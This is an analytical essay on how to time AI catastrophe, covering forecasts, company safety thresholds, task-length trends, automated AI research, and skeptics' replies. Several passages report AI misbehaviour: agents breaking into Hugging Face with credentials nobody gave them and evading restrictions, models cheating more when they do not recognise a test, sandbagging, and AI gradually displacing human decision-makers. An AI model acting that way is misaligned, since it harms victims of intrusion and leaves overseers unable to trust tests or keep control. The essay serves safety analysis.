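Metaculus, a website where members of the public make forecasts, has two questions that help to isolate the effect of robotics. The first is when "weakly general" AI will arrive, meaning a system that can pass a conversation test, solve Winograd schemas, do well on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam and learn an old video game. The second is when "general" AI will arrive, which would also have to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car from ordinary instructions. During 2025 the median forecast was in the late 2020s for weakly general AI and in the early 2030s for general AI.

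Both dates are outdated after a year of fast progress, so the gap of several years between them is more informative than either date. The robot requirement accounts for only part of that gap, because the question about general AI also includes harder tests of conversation, knowledge and programming.

Katja Grace and her colleagues found a much larger gap when they surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Taken together, the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and even odds that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be almost the same. Both questions also include manual work, so the 69-year gap must come mostly from the wording, perhaps because people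 think of more difficulties when they consider a whole job.

The answers were also unstable. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations, so the dates moved 13 and 48 years closer.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, forecast a much earlier date. It gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

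| Milestone | Does it need manual skill? | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI (Amodei) | No | Could be 1–2 years away | January 2026 |
| AI better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (AI Futures Project) | No | 35–65% chance before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | No | Median in the late 2020s | 2025 |
| General AI (Metaculus) | Yes | Median in the early 2030s | 2025 |
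| Machines better at every task (survey) | Yes | Even odds by 2047 | 2023 |
| Machines better at every occupation (survey) | Yes | Even odds by 2116 | 2023 |

The definitions that leave out manual work have the earliest dates. But the table exaggerates how much the definition matters, because different people made these forecasts at different times, and those who expect fast progress may be more likely to choose a cognitive definition. Still, a politician who cites the survey's 2116 date as a reason not to worry about AI is relying on a forecast that covers surgeons and roofers as well as programmers.

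### Human-level AI as a clock

A definition of human-level AI that leaves out manual work doesn't depend on progress in robotics, but AI still has to match people at every cognitive skill to meet it. That could take a long time, because AI systems are very uneven. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe models that perform like experts on many difficult tasks and fail at others that most people find simple. They propose measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses. A profile is more useful than one overall verdict for forecasting a catastrophe, because AI would need only some skills to cause it.

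AI can become dangerous before it reaches human level. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the model was well below the company's own human researchers and engineers, but that it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A forecaster who was waiting for human-level AI would have missed this danger.

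People also disagree about whether human-level AI has arrived. In *Nature* in 2026, Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that AI already has human-level intelligence, partly because models now pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that such claims redefine the term, which used to mean flexible competence across many environments, including new ones. They say some people now use it to mean high benchmark scores or the ability to do a share of paid work.

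They add that similar behavior can come from very different processes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to pick out photographs that contained people, and the birds could do it with new photographs, but nobody concluded that they reasoned as people do. Language models often rated news sources much as human judges did, but the models stayed confident when the evidence was thin and the people withheld judgment.

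Their argument is a good reason not to trust a model's judgment merely because its answers look right. Some of their other evidence is now outdated. They said AI solved open mathematical problems by rapidly searching and recombining known techniques, but AI systems have since solved much harder and more famous problems. How an AI gets a result also matters less than the result itself for predicting when AI could become dangerous, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Marcus himself thinks AI can be dangerous without being AGI.

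Money makes the dispute harder to settle. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that independent experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI, because some of Microsoft's rights depended on such a declaration. The companies evidently did not expect the milestone to be obvious.

An early declaration could do harm. If a company announces AGI and nothing terrible happens that year, many people who expected catastrophe to follow AGI will conclude that the warnings were wrong. A late declaration is just as likely, since critics can always point to some skill that is still missing. Human-level AI therefore fails the condition that people can tell when a milestone has been reached, whether or not the definition includes robotics. It also gives little lead time, since catastrophes that require only cognitive skills would already be possible.

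### Thresholds in safety frameworks

AI companies also use narrower milestones called capability thresholds. Each is a specified level of skill in one dangerous domain that triggers safeguards when a model reaches it. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it can do the work of the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. The company decided, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed CB-1 but not CB-2. It put extra safeguards on the version it sells to the public and gives only vetted users direct access to the other version.

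Anthropic's definition of CB-1 assumes that a person makes the weapon, so the company can find that a model has crossed the threshold without knowing anything about robots.

Other companies' frameworks cover similar topics, as does the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they meet EU law's safety requirements for the most advanced models.

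| Framework | Main domains | Robotic ability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as applied in September 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behavior; hacking tests alongside | None listed |
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, hacking, AI that improves itself | None |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, manipulation, automated AI research, resisting human control | None |
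| EU code of practice, 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, manipulation | "Control physical systems" on a longer list of abilities to consider |

The EU code comes closest to including robots, but it lists control of physical systems as one of many possible sources of danger, alongside self-improvement and the ability to use software tools. None of its four main risks is about robots, and a model could create any of them without using one.

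Leaving out robots makes sense for most but not all routes to catastrophe. General-purpose models now steer robot arms quite well, and they could one day repair the machinery that AI systems need to keep running without people, or control weapons that would help a dictator do without soldiers. A company could easily add a threshold for each of these abilities now, while its models are far below it.

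These thresholds are closer than human-level AI to the dangers they are supposed to time, and testers can check them one domain at a time. They are weaker as forecasts, because a company can use a threshold to decide when to act but can learn little from it about how many months remain before the next one. The companies also set the thresholds themselves. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic explained that it had updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It may have had good reasons, since early definitions are often clumsy. But thresholds are much less useful as milestones if companies can change them while the danger is growing.

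### The length of tasks that agents complete

METR's measurements of task length avoid some of these problems, because anyone can plot the results over time. The AI Futures Project uses them to forecast when a company will have what it calls an Automated Coder. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, Kokotajlo estimated that the length of tasks agents can complete was doubling every four months. He and his colleague Eli Lifland had previously estimated five and a half months. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle, at an 80% success rate, from three years of work to one.

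The time left before agents reach a target length is

months left = doubling time × log₂(target length ÷ present length)

Suppose an agent succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a person one eight-hour day, and that a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching tasks that take a year would require about eight doublings, which is 32 months at four months per doubling or 44 months at five and a half. A three-year target would require about 1.6 more doublings, adding just over six months at the faster rate. A threefold disagreement about the target therefore changes the forecast less than the disagreement between those two doubling times. This makes the measure useful for forecasting, as long as growth stays steady.

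Long tasks are hard to test, however. METR has to pay experts to do a task to find out how long it takes people, so a month-long task takes up a month of each expert's time. Kinniment and colleagues conclude that the abilities that matter for AI research are "getting harder to measure" as they improve. The measurements could become unreliable when governments need them most.

The length of task that AI agents can complete also depends on which tasks are chosen. On METR's test, the newest agents succeed at least half the time on tasks that take people more than 16 hours. At OpenAI in October, agents finished slightly less than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Both results can be true because test tasks have clear goals and automatic checks, whereas a researcher's task may depend on a conversation from last week. How either measure changes over time is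 more informative than its current level.

### AI that does AI research

OpenAI's agents were doing AI research, the work that might matter most for the timing of every other danger. An AI system that was good at AI research could help to produce better hackers, better persuaders and better controllers for robots. In the canary method's terms, many other abilities depend on it. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* says the whole field might have reason to slow down and study safety as it nears recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

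OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents the company's measurements from November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share of tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October the agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. The task length they could handle at a given success rate had therefore more than doubled in seven months, which is consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate.

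The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were spending as much as $23,000 a day on agents, and that OpenAI says "humans are still central to AI development."

Progress of this kind may have little effect on the speed of research for a while and then a very large one. Suppose AI did a share f of all research work instantly, while people did the rest at their old pace. Research would speed up by a factor of

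1 ÷ (1 − f)

If AI did half the work, research would go twice as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Going from 90% to 99% would speed up research far more than going from nothing to half, because the people who do the remaining work are the bottleneck. OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on tasks of one length, so it can't be used as the share of research work that AI does. In practice, computing power would also limit the speedup, since researchers have to run experiments to learn whether an idea works, and running the agents takes chips that those experiments need.

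People are also poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the slowdown no longer applies, but the programmers' mistake is a good reason to measure AI's effect on speed instead of asking the people who use it.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that summer, changed the forecasts only slightly. By November, all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed down. Before that update, even the author who expected it soonest had given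 only even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

Their main evidence, an estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at one company, is thin support for such a large change. In September, Anthropic gave a much less alarming assessment, finding that Mythos 5.1 sped up its research in line with existing trends, and METR's testing supported that finding. But Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote that AI might be only one or two years away from building its next generation without people. Outsiders have no good way to settle the matter, because the companies hold most of the evidence and decide what to publish.

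The automation of AI research is a poor guide to the timing of dangers that require only skills AI already has. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, when agents at OpenAI still failed at most research tasks longer than two hours. Automated research is a better guide to the timing of AI takeover, which might require abilities that no model has yet. It could also give warning of rapid growth in robot production, which Davidson and Hadshar expect to begin only after AI has greatly sped up its own improvement.

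The main worry is that governments would have too little lead time to respond. If research sped up tenfold, a year of progress would take about five weeks, and governments rarely make laws that fast. The EU took more than three years to turn its proposed AI Act into law. Amodei proposed creating lead time by law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November. A company that trained a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei would also require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block dangerous training, but he opposes a general pause.

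The wait would be long enough to test a model but too short to write new rules, so governments would have to agree beforehand on which test results would stop the work. The wait would slow development only modestly. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, a 90-day wait would lengthen that interval to nine months at most, and probably less, because older models could keep helping.

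### Models that recognize a test

Amodei's wait, like the safety frameworks, depends on tests that reveal what a model can do and would do. Models are increasingly aware that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on December 2, 2026, covers the institute's tests of models before their release. In 96% of cases in one test of alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether somebody was evaluating it, 凤凰网 reports.

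A model that knows it is being tested may still behave as it normally would, so the 96% does not show that the model changed its behavior. Anthropic's own tests suggest that it sometimes does so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a method in which investigators examine a model's internal activity for signs that it thinks it is being tested, then judge whether that belief affected something it did. They found such an effect in 43% of the transcripts from Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic did not say in which direction the belief changed the model's behavior, or by how much.

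In a small experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, the public version of the same model, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when peralice added a line to the instructions mentioning that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% and 53%). peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took only a couple of days and the chart covers a single task. But if the pattern is general, testers could underestimate cheating by a factor of about five when the model recognizes that it is being tested.

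A model that is aware of being tested may appear safer than it is in a test of behavior. In a test of skill, it may deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging, and a company would then believe that its model was still below a threshold it had already crossed. O'Brien warns of both in *Evaluation Awareness*. There is better evidence for the first, and Anthropic thinks its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. However, the company also lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

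According to Apollo Research (2026), a safety laboratory that tests models for deception, the EU code requires developers to minimize the risk of sandbagging and to add safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. For example, if testers think a model might hide a fifth of its skill, they could set the threshold at 80% of the dangerous score. That margin would be too small if the model hid more than they estimated.

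Evidence from ordinary use is harder for a model to game, because much of it comes from work that isn't presented as a test. OpenAI's figures on research tasks come partly from ordinary use. Incidents can also correct a company's view of its models. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior from "very low" to "low," citing the incidents in which models had misbehaved during hacking tests. But an incident reveals a risk only after something has gone wrong, and a company can learn from it only if the harm is small enough to survive.

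### Counting who makes the decisions

Some warnings don't require testing a model. In the RAND study *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose measuring who has the power to make decisions, using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a matter by agreeing among themselves, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The researchers suggest tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and how many of their members are people.

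A committee of five that decides by majority shows how this works. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten ways to choose three members out of five. Suppose the committee replaces its human members with AI systems one at a time:

| AI members | Human members | Coalitions of three with no people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 of 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 of 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 of 10 |
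| 3 | 2 | 1 of 10 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 of 10 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 of 10 |

The first two replacements seem harmless because every majority still includes a person. After the third, the AI systems can outvote the people whenever the systems agree with each other, and three copies of one model would probably agree more often than three officials would. Someone watching only for bad decisions might not notice anything at that point.

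People can also lose power without losing a vote. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control. If an AI system shortlists candidates for a job, the five people on the committee still choose, but only among the names it gives them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this the subtlest way to lose control, because nobody sees the options the system left out.

In the model's end state, one minimal coalition decides everything. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might not be able to reverse this if AI systems were in charge: the systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have forgotten how to do the work, and removing AI from so many institutions would be expensive and complicated. A human junta would also meet the mathematical condition, so who is in the coalition matters as well as its size.

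Moon and Boudreaux want governments to set a minimum human presence in decisions about elections, weapons and essential services. They also want organizations to check whether they could still restore human decision-making. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI system's advice, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision one system handles. RAND is developing "agency audits" that would assess these effects for each new model.

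The proposal is still mostly theory, and its signals can be ambiguous. If doctors override an AI system less often each year, they may be losing the habit of thinking for themselves, or the advice may be getting better. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by inserting deliberately bad advice and counting how many doctors caught it. The measure would also give no warning of an engineered epidemic or a sudden attack on a power grid, since neither requires anyone to hand over a decision. It is better suited to detecting loss of control, which could happen through thousands of decisions that seem sensible and involve no robots. It would also detect an army replacing its soldiers with obedient drones.

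## How skeptics answer the charge that they are timing the wrong thing

Many skeptics could agree that progress in robotics is a poor guide to when AI could cause a catastrophe and still think the warnings about AI are mistaken or badly aimed. Their replies concern how much power people give AI systems, how fast the systems improve, and how much harm early alarm does. Some of these replies replace robotics with another measure of timing, and others use no such measure.

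### Access instead of intelligence

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and longtime critic of language models, agrees with LeCun that they are an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI, but he has never taken that to mean they are safe. In his spring 2023 essay *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, he distinguished the risk from superintelligent machines from the risk of what he called "Mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely used and connected to the outside world. He argued that the critical variable is often power, which in practice usually means access. In principle, he wrote, a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world.

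Marcus described how mediocre AI might lead to mass death. Criminals and terrorists could use language models for fraud, propaganda and fundraising, and such terrorism could lead to nuclear war or the deliberate release of a pathogen worse than Covid-19. He used a 1% chance of disaster as a thought experiment and said nobody knew the real figure. He also asked readers to worry about more than "Skynet and robots taking over the world."

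He therefore replaces the robot milestone with access, meaning how many people use AI systems and what those systems can reach. When he wrote, the company Adept had just raised $350 million to let language models operate any software tool. Access has an advantage over most other milestones because people can withhold it. American missile crews, for instance, need two officers to turn their keys together, so no one person can launch a missile alone.

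People don't always decide what an AI system can reach. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used login details that nobody had given them, so someone who tracked only official permissions would have missed the attack. A more skillful system can find more ways into the same network, so access depends partly on intelligence.

By December 2025 Marcus was making a related argument about control. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports him saying that nobody can really align language models because they lack world models. Developers tell the models not to make things up, and they do it anyway. LeCun started from the same premise but told Handelsblatt that language models are not dangerous. Marcus's conclusion is more plausible for any system that people connect to something important, where a machine that doesn't reliably follow instructions is a hazard.

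Marcus has been less careful about dates. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published AI 2027, a scenario in which superintelligent AI destroys humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* (2026) quotes Marcus calling it a "work of fiction." After Kokotajlo's group moved its dates back, Marcus wrote in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that AGI was never going to arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. He complained that the United States had built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth.

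That confidence now looks misplaced. Todd estimates that AI has progressed at 70 to 90% of the speed in the AI 2027 scenario (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Todd also recalls that in July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, made a forecast about AI's progress in mathematics, which Marcus dismissed as "pure fantasy". By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open problems.

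These mistakes barely weaken the 2023 argument, because it never relied on AGI being far away. If mediocre AI helps terrorists, better AI will probably help them more. But better AI might cause fewer accidents, so progress could reduce one of the dangers Marcus described while increasing the other.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, who called the belief that robotics must stay hard "false comfort," has developed a broader alternative with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet and object to treating it as a separate species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that readers who adopted their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing might not have understood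 it. Their thesis does not depend on models being weak, so better models don't automatically refute it.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish ability, which is how well a system can do a task, from power, which is how much it can change the world around it. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of ten thousand years ago but far more power, because they have better tools and institutions. On this view, a very able AI system has little power until people give it some.

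Skeptics expect people to be slow to trust AI with decisions wherever mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a real hospital. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious, and regulators more so. An AI system would have to work well on unimportant tasks before anyone trusted it with important decisions.

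Narayanan and Kapoor would also put most of the protection against misuse where attacks arrive, and would use AI to strengthen it. When a model is asked to write a friendly email with a link in it, the request doesn't show whether the sender is a shop or a scammer, but an email filter can check where the link goes.

On the skeptics' view, the thing to watch would be how much consequential work people hand over to AI. Their arguments don't support using progress in robotics to predict when AI could cause a catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, in a follow-up essay called *AGI is not a milestone*, that no single level of AI ability brings sudden effects.

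Todd's review of forecasts provides a partial test, because he compared predictions from the past two years with what had happened by October 2026.

| Question | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
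| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (expert forecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Large effects on economic output and employment by now | None (most forecasters) | None |

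Nearly everyone underestimated what AI would be able to do, but most people correctly expected the economy to hardly change yet. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts, and it also fits Kokotajlo's warning against judging AI by economic growth.

One of their predictions has held up less well. In the 2025 essay, they predicted that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But in the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, an AI system raised far more than professional fundraisers. This is evidence against the prediction, although the sums were too small for it to be conclusive.

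Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) respond to the summer's events in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, they list OpenAI agents that communicated through an old wiki site despite restrictions and others that attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. They write that AI safety researchers have largely treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment that will deepen as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan look for a middle ground between those researchers and the cybersecurity community.

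The incidents support one part of the 2025 essay, its recommendation to control AI systems from outside, with monitoring, automatic cut-offs and as few permissions as possible, so that safety would not depend on a model's good behavior. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests went wrong where such controls were missing or faulty.

The incidents are harder to reconcile with the idea that AI gets power only as people come to trust it. Nobody had decided that OpenAI's agents were reliable enough to run commands on another company's servers. The agents gained that power because they were able to get past weak defenses.

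Slow adoption also protects only the places that adopt slowly. Hospitals may take ten years to trust an AI system, but AI companies use their own models immediately, sometimes before releasing them. *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (Klonick, 2026) reports that OpenAI said one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased system more capable than its public ones. A catastrophe could begin with the least cautious organization, so the average speed of adoption is a poor guide to when one might happen. Adoption by AI laboratories, armies and security services matters more.

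*AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the 2025 essay is popular because people would like it to be true. Michael Jordan similarly explains the opposite view by saying that young researchers who resign over AI risk want to feel virtuous. The first explanation may be right, but neither is evidence against the view it explains.

### Gradual progress and safety standards

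In Seoul in October, LeCun told journalists that AI develops gradually across many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule humanity, 박 reports. He said developers can adjust language models so that they don't give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

In an essay that the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes, Rodney Brooks wrote that somewhat less intelligent and less belligerent machines will come before any evil superintelligence, grumpy machines before those, and merely annoying ones before the grumpy ones. Schneier agreed in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* (2023) that people would see new security risks coming long before they arrived.

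Air travel did become safe in much this way. In early 1954 two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the accidents to metal fatigue, and engineers designed later airliners to withstand it. Learning from accidents works when the early failures are small enough for society to survive and engineers have time to fix each problem before the next one appears.

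With AI, there may be less time than that. If the length of task that agents can complete doubles every four months, as Kokotajlo estimated, it grows eightfold in a year, even though each new model is only somewhat better than the last. Todd admits that he underestimated progress partly because he misjudged this kind of growth, and regulators could easily do the same. Under steady doubling, a test score that rises from 2% to 4% would later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, but he had tended to expect it to reach only 12%.

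The comparison with jets also fails on testing, because some AI models behave differently when they recognize a test, while a wing bends by the same amount whether or not it is being tested. Safety standards for AI would therefore have to rely less on inspections before release than aviation does, and more on limiting what a system can do if it misbehaves.

Even gradual improvement in ability can produce sudden harm. Schneier worries about "class breaks," in which one flaw lets an attacker compromise every system of the same type at once. The PHP flaws could have been a class break. Schneier wrote that internet-connected cars with drivers already have most of the risks of driverless cars. He therefore thought people should worry about catastrophic risk from AI and robotics, even though he expected to see new dangers coming. By his account, the danger comes from connecting machines to the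 physical world and has little to do with how skillful robot hands are.

LeCun's argument also rules out only the sudden appearance of a superhuman system. Human control could still erode through thousands of small decisions, and a person could cause a catastrophe with a virus without needing to dominate anyone. For these dangers, gradual progress would mean that the yearly risk rises gradually.

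The reply that progress will be gradual doesn't depend on robots, although LeCun added in Seoul that today's AI isn't clever enough to control humanity, a judgment based on the poor understanding of the physical world he sees in robots. On its own, the reply gives us a series of small warnings to watch for instead of a single milestone, and several such warnings arrived in 2026. A skeptic who expects Brooks's grumpy machines to appear first should explain why agents that break into a company to cheat on a test are not an example. LeCun blames leaky sandboxes, but by his own argument repairing them is only part of the response, because he is relying on people to learn from each mild incident how much worse the next might be.

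### The costs of early alarm

Several skeptics say the warnings are doing harm now, whatever happens later. LeCun told Forlini that it is "incredibly destructive" for company leaders to say AI could kill everyone, because it terrifies the public, and that it is terrible marketing. Forlini cites a Financial Times report that some staff at AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute had sought counseling or taken time off because they feared their work could cause serious harm.

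Jordan told Cerf that talk of superintelligence is harmless as science fiction but "very, very harmful" once it dominates public debate. He thinks it damages technological development, young people and the outlook of whole countries. He dismissed the companies' calls for a slowdown as being for show. In his view, they intend to keep going, want total control over how the government regulates them, and will use saving humanity as an excuse when they miss their financial targets.

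Rules motivated by fear of AI could also favor the largest companies. Suppose a law required safety tests costing $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose annualized revenue was about $65 billion in September by Todd's figures, would spend less than 0.02% of it on the tests. A startup with revenue of $20 million would spend half. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by applying the law only to the most capable models, but the leading companies will have the most influence over which models it covers.

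Restrictions on AI models also hurt Hugging Face directly. The Trump administration had made OpenAI and Anthropic limit their models' hacking skills as a condition of releasing them. As a result, Hugging Face could not use those models to defend itself in July and turned to Chinese ones, according to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organizations to develop open security tools. Platformer considers the alliance mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. The complaint behind it is still fair, since a restriction meant to stop attackers also hindered the company under attack.

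Klonick argues that self-serving hype about the breach steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A regulator who believes an AI system went rogue may restrict models, while one who believes a company ran a careless test may regulate testing and make the company pay for the damage. But both descriptions fit the July attack, and a government can require better test environments and still limit what the most dangerous models may do.

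Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, disagrees with him about how alarmed to be about AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that he considers autonomous agents the central threat, because they can breach computer systems and manipulate people. Agents can do both without robots. He wants guardrails like those on nuclear weapons, with institutions and treaties to govern AI.

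The charge that alarm is a business strategy does not fit Bengio well. He runs a nonprofit, LawZero, which has received 300 million Canadian dollars from the governments of Canada and Germany to build safe AI. Jordan himself told Cerf that Bengio is "a little different" because he works directly on safety. A warning can also be true even if the person giving it profits from it.

A milder version of the complaint is that alarm about the distant future distracts from present harm. In 2023 Narayanan, Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard argued that most people who signed a public statement about extinction probably thought runaway AI was still a long way off, so more urgent risks, such as inequality and AI in the hands of power-hungry governments, should get more weight. Schneier, who had signed the statement, agreed and said he had meant only that AI deserved about as much effort as future pandemics,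 which he called "a really low bar."

The premise about timing is weaker now that some forecasters expect AI to beat top experts within a year or two. Marcus accepted the premise in 2023 but had an answer even then. Sepsis kills fewer people than cancer, he wrote, but nobody concludes that doctors should stop working on sepsis. His argument holds as long as work on one problem doesn't use up money and attention that the other needs. Some measures, such as better defenses against hackers, help with both.

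Alarm does real harm, which is a good reason to choose precautions that don't weaken defenders or frighten people needlessly. But that harm isn't evidence about when the danger will arrive. A government weighing a false alarm against a missed catastrophe should count the harm as a downside of acting, and it is the same whether capable robots are five years away or fifty.

### Forecasters who changed their dates

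Skeptics can point out that forecasters keep changing their minds. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had given later dates than the AI 2027 authors, and it reports that three of them moved gradually toward its dates during 2025. Two of the three, Kokotajlo and Lifland, moved back to earlier dates in early 2026. In November they and their colleagues at the AI Futures Project moved much further. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel had brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028.

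News about coding agents explains much of the change in the spring. Kokotajlo gave four reasons, all connected with METR's task-length measurements or newly released models. Over the summer, the group also began using the speedup that AI gives programmers and the companies' revenue as evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group did this partly because nobody knows what task length would correspond to full automation of programming.

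The November change came mainly from METR. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Treating the 80% as a share of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same figure:

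2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

At that pace, a year of progress takes about seven months. Three months earlier, even under the group's most aggressive model, the chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November was less than 4%.

Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when AI could replace the best human AI researchers:

| Method | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's judgment about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
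| Extend the speedup that employees say AI gives them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only versions that match the 1.7 estimate | February 2027 |

The methods agree fairly well, but they are not independent because most extend recent trends at one or a few companies. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true speed anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration in each case, its contribution is a factor of about 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues use 1.2 for May in one version of the model, so at the low end AI's contribution would hardly have grown since the spring. They published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions.

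A skeptic could fairly conclude that the dates are unreliable. But they could be wrong in either direction, and Todd found that over 18 months most forecasts of AI's abilities were too late. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. Todd says that anyone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well.

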